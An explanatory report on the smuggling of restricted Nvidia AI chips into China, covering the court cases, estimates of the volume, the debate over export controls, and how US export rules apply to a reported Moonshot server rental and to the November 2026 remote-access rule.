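If the 32 servers are in Qingyang without a licence, they are a small part of a large trade. Court cases are the best evidence of it, because defendants can contest the facts and some have admitted them. Prosecutors in four federal cases since 2025 describe the same smuggling route, which uses shell companies and false paperwork, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

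### The court cases

The largest case concerns Super Micro, the reported maker of the Qingyang servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China, as Freifeld reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s.

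Prosecutors say the buyer, a company in Southeast Asia, could neither store nor use so many servers, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors give a figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth of servers reached China. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's count, that is about 16,000 chips, or 64 times the number in the reported Moonshot contract.

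Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that may matter to his defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish Liaw's part in it or how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

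The other cases are smaller. The table combines the charges with Epoch AI's chip counts:

| Case | Goods | Value | Charge | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (New York) | About 80,000 chips, including H200s and B200s | $2.5 billion | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the US | One guilty plea; Liaw pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global (Texas) | H100s and H200s, of which about 1,800 are believed to have reached China | At least $160 million, including failed exports | Smuggling and unlawful export | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
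| ALX Solutions (California) | About 1,600 H100s | Tens of millions of dollars | Export without a licence | Two arrests in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor (Florida) | 400 A100s, the generation before Hopper | About $3.9 million in payments from China | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, money laundering | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Aperia and others (Singapore) | About 15,600 H100s | $390 million | Fraud | Aperia's chief executive pleaded not guilty |

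Grunewald writes that Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI lists Aperia separately from another defendant, Li Ming, but the two entries probably belong to one case, because their values add up to the $390 million that Singapore's prosecutors named.

None of the published allegations mentions Qingyang or Lingmeixin. The cases give a one-sided picture of the trade, because US prosecutors can reach sellers and shippers in America much more easily than buyers in China. Selling the chips inside China is not a crime, according to Epoch AI and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025).

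### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to customs records reported by Bloomberg and cited by Grunewald. It rented chips in the region to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed's ties to China raised doubts about whether it met that condition. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China.

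US officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request and found about 86,000 chips, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

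Nvidia's explanation could be true, since a company may buy chips before its data centres are ready. But 50,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price cost about $1.7 billion, and they would earn nothing while they sat in a warehouse. A list of serial numbers and locations, checked by someone other than Nvidia, would be much better evidence than a statement by the company that sold the chips.

Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one". His assurance became harder to rely on in November, when he admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying for China. He resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, Reuters reported. According to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Chinese government called the spying claims "groundless", and Megaspeed says that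 she left in August 2025 and that it did "lawful business".

Hours after Huang's return on 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place. A committee of officials from several departments makes such decisions and needs much less proof than a criminal court, so the listing is weaker evidence than Sun's guilty plea. Its immediate effect is that suppliers need a licence to provide the companies with anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume denial.

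Officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner when the US announced it was adding the company to the Entity List. Singapore is continuing its own investigation, Liang reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

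Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald cautions that these shipments may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

### Estimates of the total

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, measured by 8-bit speed, had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate for the actual number of chips is 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. These figures exclude offshore rental.

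Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. For the export side, it added up the chips in public allegations (about 157,000, or 282,000 H100-equivalents) and corrected for errors and undiscovered schemes. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers (probably 38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The middle estimate is 530,000 from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

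In simplified form, the calculation on the export side is:

**total = alleged chips × share that is real and reached China ÷ share detected**

If three quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all those in the smaller cases reached China, the total is about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after a 20% reduction for inaccurate reports. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, which would put the total at about 610,000. If they detect 80%, the total is 190,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips, the 610,000 estimate falls to about 430,000.

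*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a middle estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a check, CNAS researchers found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000 chips. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI based part of its model on the CNAS one and both rely on many of the same news reports.

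SemiAnalysis instead tracks where Nvidia's chips are made and shipped, compares this with the data centres known to have installed them, and treats much of the difference as diversion. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they need, ended up in China. It gives neither a chip count nor a range.

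Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the 1.5 gigawatts into "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. That is too low once servers, networking and cooling are included. The 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case would have needed over 100 megawatts, or at least 1.25 kilowatts each, and a B300 needs closer to 2 kilowatts. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and 1.2 million chips. This range is higher than Epoch AI's middle figure, but it also covers most of 2026.

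SemiAnalysis published some of its supporting data in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Most of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent first, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may export. Nanos and colleagues argue that the price indicates which are AI servers, because shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They value the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $450,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be nearly 200,000 chips in less than a year.

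*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Epoch AI's Juniewicz, reports a similar mismatch for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. These figures are consistent with large-scale smuggling but do not prove it, because trade records do not show which chips are inside a server. They are still useful because they do not depend on how many smugglers get caught.

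Two former senior Biden administration officials gave the lowest estimate, about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in China. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reported the figure in July 2025, citing Bloomberg. It now looks much too low, because the servers that prosecutors say reached China in April and May of that year would alone account for about 16,000 chips.

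| Estimate | Period | Chips | Range | 256 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two former officials | To mid-2025 | 25,000 | Not given | 1% |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 0.2% |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million | 0.05% |
| SemiAnalysis, converted from 1.5 gigawatts | To late 2026 | 750,000 to 1.2 million | Not given | 0.02% to 0.03% |

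Epoch AI's middle figure is equivalent to about 1,800 contracts of Moonshot's reported size. Measured by 8-bit speed, the contract is 0.09% of Epoch AI's total. These shares only give a sense of scale, because the servers may well have entered China in 2026, after most of the periods the estimates cover.

### Whether leaks mean that the controls fail

Critics argue that the controls hurt the United States more than China because Chinese companies get restricted chips anyway, American companies lose sales they could have made openly, and China has more reason to build its own chips. Nvidia agrees about lost sales and Chinese competition but has long rejected the claim that restricted chips are diverted to China. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. A few weeks later Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said that chip smuggling clearly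 existed. Nvidia has since called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

If Nvidia is right about that, the controls keep almost all restricted chips out of China and are hard to call a failure. Epoch AI's figures suggest a more mixed result. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3% of the world's, so China has roughly 9% of the world total even with them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented offshore together provide almost half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Whether the controls have failed depends on how much computing power China would have had without them, which none of these estimates measures.

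The sales Nvidia lost to the US controls are those to Chinese companies that would have bought chips and could not. Diverted chips are not lost sales, because Nvidia or its partners already got paid for every one, including Megaspeed's $4.6 billion worth. The lost sales were large in 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, because Chinese companies had by then imported almost $18 billion worth of that chip. By 2026 Beijing was blocking many purchases itself, so lifting the US controls would not bring back all of Nvidia's former business. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington decided to allow them.

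Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis would let Chinese developers rent American chips abroad, because the profits go to American companies, the United States can monitor the use and cut it off, and China has slightly less reason to use its own chips. They support other restrictions, though, and prefer the MATCH Act, a bill aimed at chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives two reasons to doubt that controls will quickly produce a strong Chinese rival: limits on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of mass production, and the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Beijing also wanted independence from American technology before most of the controls existed, so lifting them would probably not change that.

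The Chinese government objects to the controls on other grounds. In July 2026 it denounced new chip curbs in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). But Beijing is also holding up imports of chips that Washington had approved, which weakens its objection.

People who think the controls work can cite the high price of B300 servers in China, the small lots that brokers in Shenzhen chased, and Moonshot's search for chips abroad. The two former Biden officials are in this group, since one of them thought 25,000 chips were no cause for concern. CNAS is more pessimistic and writes that smuggling probably undermines the controls significantly, but it concludes that the government should enforce them better rather than abandon them.

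The price is the best of these arguments, and it also suggests that enforcement matters. The Chinese premium on B300 servers grew mainly after the Super Micro charges, though rising demand also contributed. The controls seem to have had much less effect in 2025. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reproduces a distributor's comment to the Financial Times that summer that the trade was "like a seafood market" with no shortage.

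The small lots are weaker evidence, because some Chinese internet companies were reportedly buying servers by the thousand. Moonshot's search abroad is also weak evidence, because offshore rental was legal and a company with plenty of chips at home might still have wanted to rent more.

Training and inference need very different numbers of chips, but both sides tend to treat the controls as a single test that China passes or fails. The 2,000 to 3,000 chips that Unemployment Labs estimated for K3's training are around half a percent of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Controls that leak even a little will not stop a well-funded company from training one large model. Serving millions of users or running many experiments at once takes far more chips. Moonshot's waiting list for new subscribers is what one would expect if the controls limit how widely Chinese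 companies can use their models more than whether they can build them.

The US has put little money into enforcing the controls. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million, compared with a BIS enforcement budget of $55 million a year. The White House asked Congress to raise the whole agency's budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026, and CNAS argued that fines would cover the increase. CNAS also proposed rewards for whistleblowers and a requirement to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands.

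### Chips that report their location

CNAS also recommended building location verification into chips. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A round trip between Singapore and Shanghai, which are about 3,800 kilometres apart, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since the network may be congested, and an owner can prevent any reply by keeping the chip offline. But BIS would know which chips had stopped responding and who had bought them, which could have replaced the argument over warehouses in the Megaspeed case.

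The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make a check of this kind compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The department could choose timed signals, company declarations or inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which would give owners time to move hardware before inspectors arrived.

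The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Even if it is feasible, a built-in location check carries a commercial risk. China's internet regulator has already questioned whether American chips contain backdoors, and the check would give the regulator and foreign customers more reason to worry.

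In November lawmakers were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three export-control bills. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which BIS can currently license. Negotiators were due to release the text within days. Even if the location requirement becomes law this winter, Commerce could wait until late 2027 to apply it, and servers already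 running in China would not have to comply.

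## Whether the contract was against US law

In August 2026, US law required a licence to send a B300 to China but did not generally prohibit a Chinese company from renting one over a network. The reported contract involves both acts, because someone had to bring the servers into China before Moonshot could rent them there. Whether each party broke the law depends on what it did with the servers and what it knew about them.

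### How US law follows a server

The Export Administration Regulations cover three kinds of transaction. An export sends goods out of the United States, a reexport sends them from one foreign country to another, and a transfer changes their user or use within a country. For example, an American company could export a server to Malaysia, a trader could reexport it to Shenzhen, and the buyer there could transfer it by selling it to a company in Beijing.

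The licence requirement for China applies to all three. It covers data centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and the computers that contain them. The B300's TPP is more than eleven times that limit.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and Super Micro assembles some of its servers outside the United States. US export controls still apply to them under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers an advanced chip or computer made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the factory depends on equipment derived from them, as practically every advanced chip factory does. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies to shipments to any country, as Morrison Foerster notes. A B300 server therefore needs a licence from BIS to enter China even if it has never been in the United States.

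BIS keeps a record of every licence it grants, so it could quickly check whether it had licensed anyone to send these servers to Qingyang.

### What a party has to know

A company that exports, reexports or transfers controlled goods without a required licence breaks the rules even if it does so by mistake. BIS can fine it up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. The maximum fine for a transaction worth 432 million yuan would be about $130 million. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, and can bring up to 20 years in prison.

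A separate provision, General Prohibition Ten, covers people who handle the goods later. It forbids anyone to order, buy, store, use, sell, lend or finance goods knowing that someone has exported them unlawfully or is about to. Even a company that bought a server in good faith must stop using it once it learns that the server was exported unlawfully, unless BIS gives permission.

In these rules, "knowledge" includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, according to the definition that BIS (2009) quoted in an opinion on cloud computing. The regulations allow officials to infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A buyer who doesn't ask about a licence because he expects a bad answer can therefore count as knowing that there is none.

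### The parties in turn

Nobody has publicly identified the company that sent the servers to China. If an exporter shipped them directly to China, BIS would only have to prove the shipment, the type of chip and the lack of a licence. In the known smuggling cases, though, the servers usually went to a buyer in a third country first. In August 2026 a sale to a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent generally needed no licence, so the exporter would have broken the law only if it knew that the servers would go on to China. As evidence of that knowledge, investigators would look for messages about the real destination, false papers, or an order too large for the buyer's data centre. Whoever then sent the servers to China without a licence would be liable regardless of what they knew.

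The drinks company that sold the servers to Lingmeixin may have imported them itself. If it bought them inside China, its sale to Lingmeixin was still a transfer to a new user and needed a licence. To impose a fine, BIS would have to prove that the sale took place and that the servers contained B300 chips. The loan papers are some evidence of both, but an invoice with serial numbers would be much stronger.

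Lingmeixin bought and stored the servers, so General Prohibition Ten applies to it if it knew they had been imported unlawfully. Ignorance would be hard to believe, because it bought American servers from a liquor seller in a market where they cost several times the American price. Its best defence would be a copy of a licence, or at least a written assurance from the seller that one existed. It is less clear whether renting the servers to Moonshot was a further transfer. The regulations define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the goods. Moonshot would have used the servers, but it would have received only a connection to them if they stayed in a data centre under Lingmeixin's control. The rental would look much more like a transfer if Moonshot's own staff ran the hardware.

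Zhongguancun Bank lent the money, and General Prohibition Ten covers financing. The bank could hardly deny knowing what it was paying for, because its loan papers describe the servers and give their location. BIS would still have to prove that the bank knew, or thought it highly probable, that nobody had a licence for the servers. In October 2024 BIS published guidance reminding banks that the prohibition applies to their loans and advising them to look into warning signs. A Beijing bank that lends in yuan may never have read it. Not having read it would help the bank more against a criminal charge than against a civil penalty, because a prosecutor has to prove that the bank knew its conduct was unlawful.

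The case against Moonshot would need the most proof. BIS would first have to show that the contract is genuine, which Moonshot disputes, and then that Moonshot ordered or used the servers while knowing of the unlawful import. Smuggling prosecutions so far have targeted sellers and shippers, so it is untested whether a customer who only logs in remotely "uses" the hardware in the legal sense. Running a program on a rented server is use in the ordinary sense, and BIS warned companies in May 2025 guidance on Huawei's AI chips that merely using a chip made in breach of US rules could violate General Prohibition Ten.

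Knowledge would probably be easier to prove. A renter can check a chip's model with a single command in Nvidia's software, and the White House had publicly accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Blackwell chips two weeks before the date of the loan contracts. Moonshot could answer that it believed the owner had a licence, or that it rented through an intermediary and thought the servers were abroad. If it was still using the servers after 3 November, when Bloomberg asked for comment, neither answer would excuse that later use.

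The timing of the import could also matter, because the regulations forbid anyone to cause or aid a violation. Lingmeixin used its agreement with Moonshot to get the loan for the servers. If the servers were still outside China at that point, the agreement may have helped to bring them in, but if they were already in a Chinese warehouse, it cannot have caused the import. Customs or shipping records would show when the servers entered China and who imported them.

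US prosecutors would have trouble getting any of the Chinese companies into court, so being added to the Entity List is a more likely penalty.

### Why offshore rental was different

If Moonshot had rented the same 32 servers in Jakarta from an Indonesian owner, it would probably have stayed within the law. This follows from BIS's advisory opinions, letters in which the bureau answers questions about its rules. In January 2009 BIS wrote that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. The provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server sends in data and gets data back, so nobody has exported the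 program.

Lawyers disagreed about how far companies could rely on these letters. DeButts (2014) thought the second letter completed the guidance on how cloud companies could lawfully serve customers abroad without export licences. In *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011), written before that letter, the law firm Nixon Peabody warned that BIS had dealt with only a few scenarios and had put the burden of compliance on the customer.

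The 2009 letter supports some of that caution. BIS said in it that different facts could lead to different obligations, and the letter dealt with customers running programs on large shared pools of machines, which is a different kind of service from a cluster reserved for one Chinese AI developer. Americans also remained barred from providing computing that they knew would directly help with missiles in certain countries or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

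BIS could also restrict remote access through the conditions it set on exporting computers from the United States. In 2009, one licence exception barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from accessing the computers it covered, in person or over a network. BIS held that this condition still applied when the owner used the computer for a cloud service, unless customers shared so many machines that nobody could tell which one they were on. BIS therefore had a way to stop Chinese companies from using chips in other countries long before November 2026, but generally did not exercise it.

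A May 2025 policy statement on AI training narrowed the freedom slightly. BIS warned that an exporter might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if the exporter knew that the company would use them to train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered Americans who supported such training. It did not cover an ordinary commercial model like Kimi unless the supplier knew of such a use. The statement would have been unnecessary if all training for Chinese companies abroad had already needed a licence.

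Journalists have described two large offshore rentals as lawful. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, nine times as many as in the reported Qingyang contract. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, traces the chips from Nvidia to Aivres, a server maker in California, and then to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat bought 32 racks for about $100 million and had them in place by October 2025. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought anything, so it knew a Chinese company would use the chips. Lawyers still called the deal completely legal. INF Tech's founder is an American citizen, so the rules on supporting military work apply to him personally. The company said it did no military research.

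Tencent gained access to Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud company with data centres mainly in Japan and Australia. Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for much of its stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the customer was Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips* quotes the newspaper's description of the strategy as "legal but geopolitically fraught".

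These are the judgments of lawyers and journalists, and no court has ruled on either deal. But they match the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), which concludes from the advisory opinions that US export controls did not bar such access before November 2026.

### When the foreign owner is Chinese

The position changes if a Chinese company owns the chips abroad. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) required exporters, from 17 November that year, to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was in Singapore or Thailand.

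The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce that rule, some companies wondered whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a memo of 31 May, states that it did, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) also describes the memo as clearing up confusion about an existing requirement.

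According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries during an 18-month enforcement gap, though Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap. BIS's announcement and its memo were only about a year apart. A company that sold chips during that year could argue that it had honestly misunderstood the rules, which would make a criminal conviction less likely, but that argument was no longer available for sales from June 2026.

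In the memo, BIS also told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice, if they otherwise followed the rules. This partly protected Chinese-owned data centres abroad and their customers. It would not have helped Lingmeixin, because sending a B300 to mainland China needed a licence whoever owned it.

The distinction between buying and renting also matters for the White House accusation about Nvidia chips in Thailand. The seller needed a licence if Moonshot bought servers there through a subsidiary, but neither Moonshot nor the owner needed one if Moonshot rented them from a Thai company.

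### The same rental in four settings

The four cases below assume an ordinary commercial rental by Moonshot in August 2026, without any known military use.

| Where the chips are and who owns them | Licence needed to deliver them | Moonshot's position as renter |
|---|---|---|
| In China, without a licence | Yes | Probably unlawful if it knew of the missing licence |
| In China, with a licence | Yes, and granted | Lawful if the licence allowed remote customers like Moonshot |
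| Abroad, owned by a foreign company | Usually not | Lawful on the usual reading of the advisory opinions |
| Abroad, owned by a Chinese company's subsidiary | Yes, since November 2023 | Lawful if the owner had a licence; otherwise probably unlawful if Moonshot knew |

If the servers were licensed for export to China, the contract's legality would depend on the licence's terms. A licence covers particular goods, companies and uses, so a permit for one Chinese buyer would not automatically have allowed sales to the drinks company and then to Lingmeixin. BIS can also set conditions on customers who use the servers remotely. Its January 2026 policy for the H200 and slower chips requires applicants to list remote users who are in China or have a Chinese parent. The B300 is too powerful for that policy, but BIS is unlikely to have set looser terms for a stronger chip. If a licence for the Qingyang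 servers exists, the application may therefore name Moonshot, which would be better evidence of the rental than the loan papers.

### What BIS now says about earlier rentals

An interim final rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, with new licence requirements for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. It also started an argument about earlier rentals. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and points out that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

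Much depends on what "for" means. Read narrowly, a chip is for the company that buys or receives it, so Indosat's racks were for Indosat. Read broadly, the racks were for INF Tech, because the seller had lined up that customer before Indosat placed its order. On the broader reading, many offshore rentals would have involved an unlicensed export all along, and General Prohibition Ten could apply to the data centres and their customers as well.

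Morrison Foerster describes the rule's claims about the legal status of such earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". BIS's own documents give several reasons to contest them. The bureau told the industry in 2009 and 2014 that remote computing was not an export, and Wiley notes that it maintained this position in several opinions. The May 2026 memo uses the same word, "for", but discusses only companies that obtain chips, not customers who log in. BIS also describes its November restrictions as new, and it gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If those services had been unlawful since 2023, BIS would have had reason to mention penalties for past services too.

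BIS can reasonably answer that its advisory opinions were about the service a data centre provides, while the licence requirement is about the earlier shipment of the chips. The requirement also dates from 2023, long after both opinions. An American exporter who knows that a whole cluster is meant for one Chinese developer is in a different position from a cloud company with thousands of unknown customers. This argument is strongest for deals like INF Tech's, where the customer was lined up before the chips were bought, and weakest where a data centre rented out chips it had already bought for general use.

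In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) said it would ensure that companies could not "circumvent" existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Getting round a restriction can be legal, so the word does not settle whether earlier rentals were illegal. A court is unlikely to settle the question soon, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual lawsuits against federal regulations. It would probably come up only if BIS tried to punish somebody for an earlier rental. The defendant could then argue that the government may not punish people under an interpretation of the law that it had not made clear in advance.

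The outcome affects Moonshot's reported use of Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, but not the servers in Qingyang, which needed a licence under either reading.

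## The November 2026 rule on remote access and its first effects

On 16 November 2026, six days after Bloomberg's report about Qingyang, BIS filed a rule that limits the computing power that data centres outside China can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. It came into force on 19 November. A cluster the size of the one in the reported Moonshot contract would exceed the new limit if it were in Malaysia or Indonesia. The rule makes little difference in Qingyang, because the servers already needed a licence to enter China.

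### What now needs a licence

The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, in effect the combined TPP of all the chips. The requirement also covers customers from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and Cuba.

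The licence is for supplying the chips, so Moonshot would not apply for one itself. If Super Micro sold servers to a data centre in Japan knowing that 500 of the chips were for Moonshot, it would need a licence before shipping them. If the data centre instead bought the chips for general use and found a Chinese customer a year after delivery, its owner or operator would need a licence for the change of use.

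The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so splitting a cluster between buildings that work together does not avoid it. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. US export rules usually don't cover foreign products with only a small share of American content, but suppliers cannot use that exception here. Data centre operators must also find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, so renting through a subsidiary in Singapore would not put Moonshot outside the rule.

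BIS will decide on applications for remote access case by case, but it presumes denial for applications to ship a B300 to China. A Chinese company can therefore still rent a large cluster abroad if BIS approves, and the first decisions will show how close the rule comes to a ban in practice.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, because it considers them less of a security threat. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the exemption covers only computing capacity used solely for these systems, and it comes with reporting duties. It should help companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run video apps and online shops, but it doesn't help Moonshot, whose product is a language model.

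Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some shipments already on their way when the rule came into force may still arrive by 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article by the research firm.

### Licences for five more countries

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Until November, a sale to a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent generally needed no licence, and smugglers in the known cases used such buyers. The Commerce Department can add more countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser.

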